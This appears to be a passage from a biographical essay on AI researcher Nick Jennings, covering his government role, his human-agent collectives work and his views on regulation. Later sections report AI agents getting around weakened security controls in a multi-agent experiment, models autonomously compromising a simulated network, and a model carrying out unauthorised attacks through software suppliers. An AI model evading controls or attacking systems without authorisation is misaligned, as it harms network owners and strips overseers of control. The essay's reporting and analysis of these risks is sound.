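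The listing is more useful as evidence of his title, which it gives as Chief Scientific Advisor for National Security. It gives his affiliation as the Government Office for Science, which had left him off its own lists of advisers. The biography beside it has him still at Southampton, so it probably dates from the time of the talk. If so, he was using the title in public at least six months before the government's written answer of 2015.

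In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about mass surveillance by the agency and GCHQ, starting the biggest public argument about British intelligence during Jennings's term. Large-scale data analysis was one of Jennings's four fields, but he did not discuss Snowden in the 2016 profile or the 2020 interview, his two fullest accounts of the job. It is unknown whether he commented at the time.

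### Sharing information across Europe

In 2016, shortly before the referendum on leaving the European Union, Jennings told Czyzewski that it was "misplaced" to think Britain could put up "very high walls" and stop sharing information around Europe. He said that sharing information where appropriate was what made countries truly secure.

He did not explain why, but a terrorist or hacker known to one country can move to another, which is better prepared if the first has shared what it knows. Deciding what is appropriate to share is difficult because an agency that shares a secret risks exposing its source.

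Jennings's argument supports cooperation more clearly than EU membership. A country outside the Union can still agree to share intelligence with its neighbours, so a supporter of leaving could have accepted everything he said. The two would then have disagreed about whether new agreements would work as well as the old ones, which Jennings did not discuss. He also had a professional reason to worry about leaving, because he thought universities would suffer if they lost European funds, partnerships and the free movement of talented people.

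### People and software as partners

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2017, Jennings said that people should no longer simply be the "masters" and technology the "slave", according to Evanson (2017), in *Machines should be 'partners' not slaves, says Imperial expert*. He argued that nobody can read all the data the modern world produces, so people need software that can work with them in teams, which he called human-agent collectives.

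The idea came from ORCHID, a five-year project funded by EPSRC. In most of Jennings's earlier systems, every agent was software. But he told Archives of IT that when his group tried to put such systems to use, people did not want them to run entirely by themselves. ORCHID therefore made people part of the system, and the Southampton and Oxford researchers brought in Tom Rodden's group at Nottingham.

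Rescue Global, a disaster response charity, tried the software after the Nepal earthquake of April 2015, while Jennings was still in office. The charity had to decide where to put water filters around Kathmandu. Its staff worked this out by hand from maps, as usual, and the ORCHID team ran its software on the same problem. The software combined satellite images, social media reports and the work of online volunteers to estimate where need was greatest. In systems of this kind, people on the ground can add observations they trust, and the software revises its estimate to fit them.

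Jennings said in Davos that the combined effort identified twelve areas of need, four of them previously unknown. He told Mori that the software found several of the charity's own areas faster than its staff did. Responders visited the additional areas and found that they were good places for filters.

The charity also had to plan which rescue teams would go where, when and with what equipment. Computers are good at this sort of problem because teams and time are limited and there are too many possible schedules to compare by hand. The software produced a plan, but the responders nearly always wanted to change part of it because they had knowledge or hunches that were not in the data. Jennings concluded that people should stay in control, with the software doing the tasks it does better.

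Running both methods on the same problem was a fair way to compare them. But this was one operation, described by one of the software's developers, and he did not say how many good sites the charity found that the software missed. That number matters for his argument because a partnership is most useful when each side catches what the other overlooks. He also did not say whether the responders' changes improved the schedule, so the example shows that experienced people wanted the final say but not that they were right to want it.

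Jennings applied the same idea to medicine. Some hospitals have two people check each cancer scan, and he thought one person and one machine would be better, because they detect different things and each can be checked against the other. This works when someone has time to think about any disagreement between them, as a doctor or a rescue planner usually does. A person defending a network against an automated attack may not have that time.

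He was optimistic about jobs, expecting AI to take over some tasks and create new work. He was more worried about hype, telling Mori that too many people expected AI to solve their hardest problems as if by magic. He feared that their disappointment would set the field back. That had not happened by August 2026, six years later, when he was describing new announcements about AI agents almost every week.

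### Advising Darktrace and Crossword

By 2020 Jennings was advising two cyber security companies, Darktrace and Crossword Cybersecurity. He had known Crossword's founder, Tom Ilube, for about twenty years, because Ilube had also founded the company that became Aerogility. Crossword was set up to turn university research into security products. Jennings advised it on working with universities and on what the national security community might want to buy. He said that nobody at Imperial, himself included, did research for the company.

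Jennings's connection with Darktrace came from his time in government. The company uses AI to protect networks, and many of its founders had worked in technical parts of the national security community, where he got to know them. He told Mori that working directly with them while he was in government would not have been appropriate, and that it became much easier after he left. In March 2020 he called the collaboration recent, which suggests that it began some years after he left. But he gave no start date for either role, and the only account of how they arose is his own.

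Both companies benefited from what he had learned in public office. This is common among former officials, but it gives him a possible financial interest in how seriously people take cyber threats. He has had other company roles too. ContactEngine named him chairman of its advisory board while he was at Imperial, and an undated Loughborough University profile lists Rebellion Defence among the start-ups he was involved with.

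He had probably left Darktrace and Crossword by July 2026. Neither appears in his entry in Loughborough University's *Register of Interests* (2026), which lists Aerogility and an advisory role at another security company, Reliance Cyber Science.

### The Royal Academy of Engineering interview

Jennings gave his fullest views on regulation in an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Academy's page is undated, but 2023 is the most likely year, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Jennings discussed whether universities should ban it as a question they had not yet settled.

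Jennings said that attackers were already using generative AI to build better cyber attacks. This made the digital systems people rely on every day more vulnerable. He wanted safeguards, but thought they should focus more on how people use AI than on the underlying technology. He preferred separate rules for each sector to a single set, because the risks differ between sectors.

He also warned against "AI exceptionalism", or treating ordinary software problems as if they were unique to AI. He pointed out that an unfair program is just as undesirable without AI, but that people rarely complain about bias in older software.

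He called the public debate about AI "overly doom laden" and said that many in the field did not believe it would take all our jobs or end humanity. He expected many systems, each with partial knowledge, that would cooperate and compete, rather than the single all-knowing system that people tended to imagine doing everything for everyone. His expectation was close to the picture in his 1992 thesis, so he had long-standing reasons to favour it.

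### What he wrote in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Jennings returned to the subject of jobs in a short Loughborough University post, *Is Artificial Intelligence a threat to your job?* (2025). He wrote that schools, universities and employers would have to adapt so that workers had the right skills. This was a little more cautious than his view in 2020, when he was simply confident that there would be plenty of work. In an article with Andrew Chadwick, listed by Times Higher Education, he argued that universities should help combat disinformation and that the threat from deepfakes, or convincing fake recordings, had not gone away.

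Jennings has continued to hold that people should stay in charge. In *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026) wrote that AI now influences every stage of research, from choosing a question to publishing the answer. They thought full automation might be possible in narrow cases but was "neither realistic nor desirable as a general model". Better AI could make it realistic, and they conceded that statements about what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. They considered it undesirable because software cannot be held accountable for the consequences of its mistakes, which would remain true of a more capable system. They feared most that researchers would disengage and stop checking.

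In August 2026, on receiving a major AI research award, Jennings argued in *The Age of AI Societies* (Jennings, 2026) that the next breakthrough would come from understanding how groups of agents interact, not from smarter agents. He wrote that the open questions include how to establish trust between agents that have never dealt with each other and how to divide responsibility within a team of agents.

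He developed the point in September with a supply chain example. One agent buys parts for a manufacturer, another sells them for a supplier, and others handle transport and storage. Each can do what its owner wants while the whole chain behaves badly. In *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it's artificial societies*, Jennings also described an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thousands of agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and got around security controls that the experimenters had deliberately weakened. He thought this was a reason for caution but not for stopping work on AI.

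### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Jennings spoke of people using AI to build better attacks, which was right but, if anything, understated the problem. By late 2026, AI models could carry out a whole attack themselves, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It was better protected than the network that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to defeat in April, and its builders had not planted a way in. The two OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

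GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version. The National Cyber Security Centre still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

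The institute estimates the length of security tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

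The same abilities help defenders, though nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Jennings did not mention this defensive use to the Academy, although Darktrace's business depends on it. The British government is testing advanced models for its own cyber defence, according to its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Carrillo (2026) reports in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* that government pilots have found and fixed more than a thousand potential weaknesses.

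His description of ChatGPT has held up less well. He told the Academy that it was very impressive but worked at its core much like predictive text on a phone. That may be a fair summary of how a language model produces words, but it would not have led anyone to expect a model that breaks into a protected network by a route its builders had not planned.

His forecast of many interacting systems looks good so far. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also expect a vast economy of AI agents, closely tied to the human one, to emerge without anyone planning it. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that making each model safe will not be enough once agents work together. But many agents can run on the same underlying model, so a world with millions of agents could be less varied than the one Jennings described. It could depend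 on a few companies, and a flaw in one model could affect many agents at once.

Jennings's claim that the next breakthrough will not come from smarter agents is harder to defend. On Zero Energy, newer models succeeded where an older one had failed every time, so improving individual models still makes a large difference. Jennings accepts that this work is far from finished. He has also spent his career studying interacting agents, and he made the claim while accepting an award for that research.

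His remark about doom was partly a claim about what experts believed. In September 2026, a scientific panel backed by the United Nations warned about safeguards after AI agents had bypassed controls in the Hugging Face test, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). The test does not refute him, because it does not show that AI will end humanity or take every job. But losing control of AI is now a mainstream scientific concern, and that concern would be hard to call hysterical. Jennings still rejects "utopia or catastrophe" as a way of thinking about the future, though he now puts more weight on the risks of agents acting together.

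### Regulating uses or models

The best argument against regulating only the uses of AI is that some dangers come with the model itself. A bank regulator can tell banks how to use AI, and a health regulator can do the same for hospitals, but neither can do much about a criminal gang that uses a general-purpose model to attack banks and hospitals. The model's developer can test it, build in safeguards or decide not to release it, but rules for banks and hospitals don't require any of this.

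Tests in 2026 support the objection. The AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. A developer or government can discover such behaviour before any bank or hospital buys the product. Carrillo reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took a similar view in October, telling developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control.

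Models that anyone can download make the problem worse, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the best ones in cyber ability. The AI Security Institute later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that the finding did not show whether downloadable models would match the most recent jumps.

Jennings had good reasons to prefer regulation by sector. Mistakes in medical diagnoses and film recommendations need different rules, and a regulator who knows the sector is more likely to get them right. He also thought it was a bad idea to regulate something without understanding it well, and he did not want to stifle innovation. Strict limits on a model's hacking ability could also deprive network defenders of a useful tool.

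These reasons make a strong case for sector rules on matters such as bias and medical safety, but they do not show that sector rules are enough for cyber attacks, where the attacker will ignore the rules and the victim may be in any sector. Rules on testing and release could cover that gap and leave most uses to the sector regulators. Jennings told the Academy that governments should avoid regulating too hard and too early, but also avoid waiting "until the horse has bolted". For a dangerous model that anyone can download, waiting until after release would be too late.
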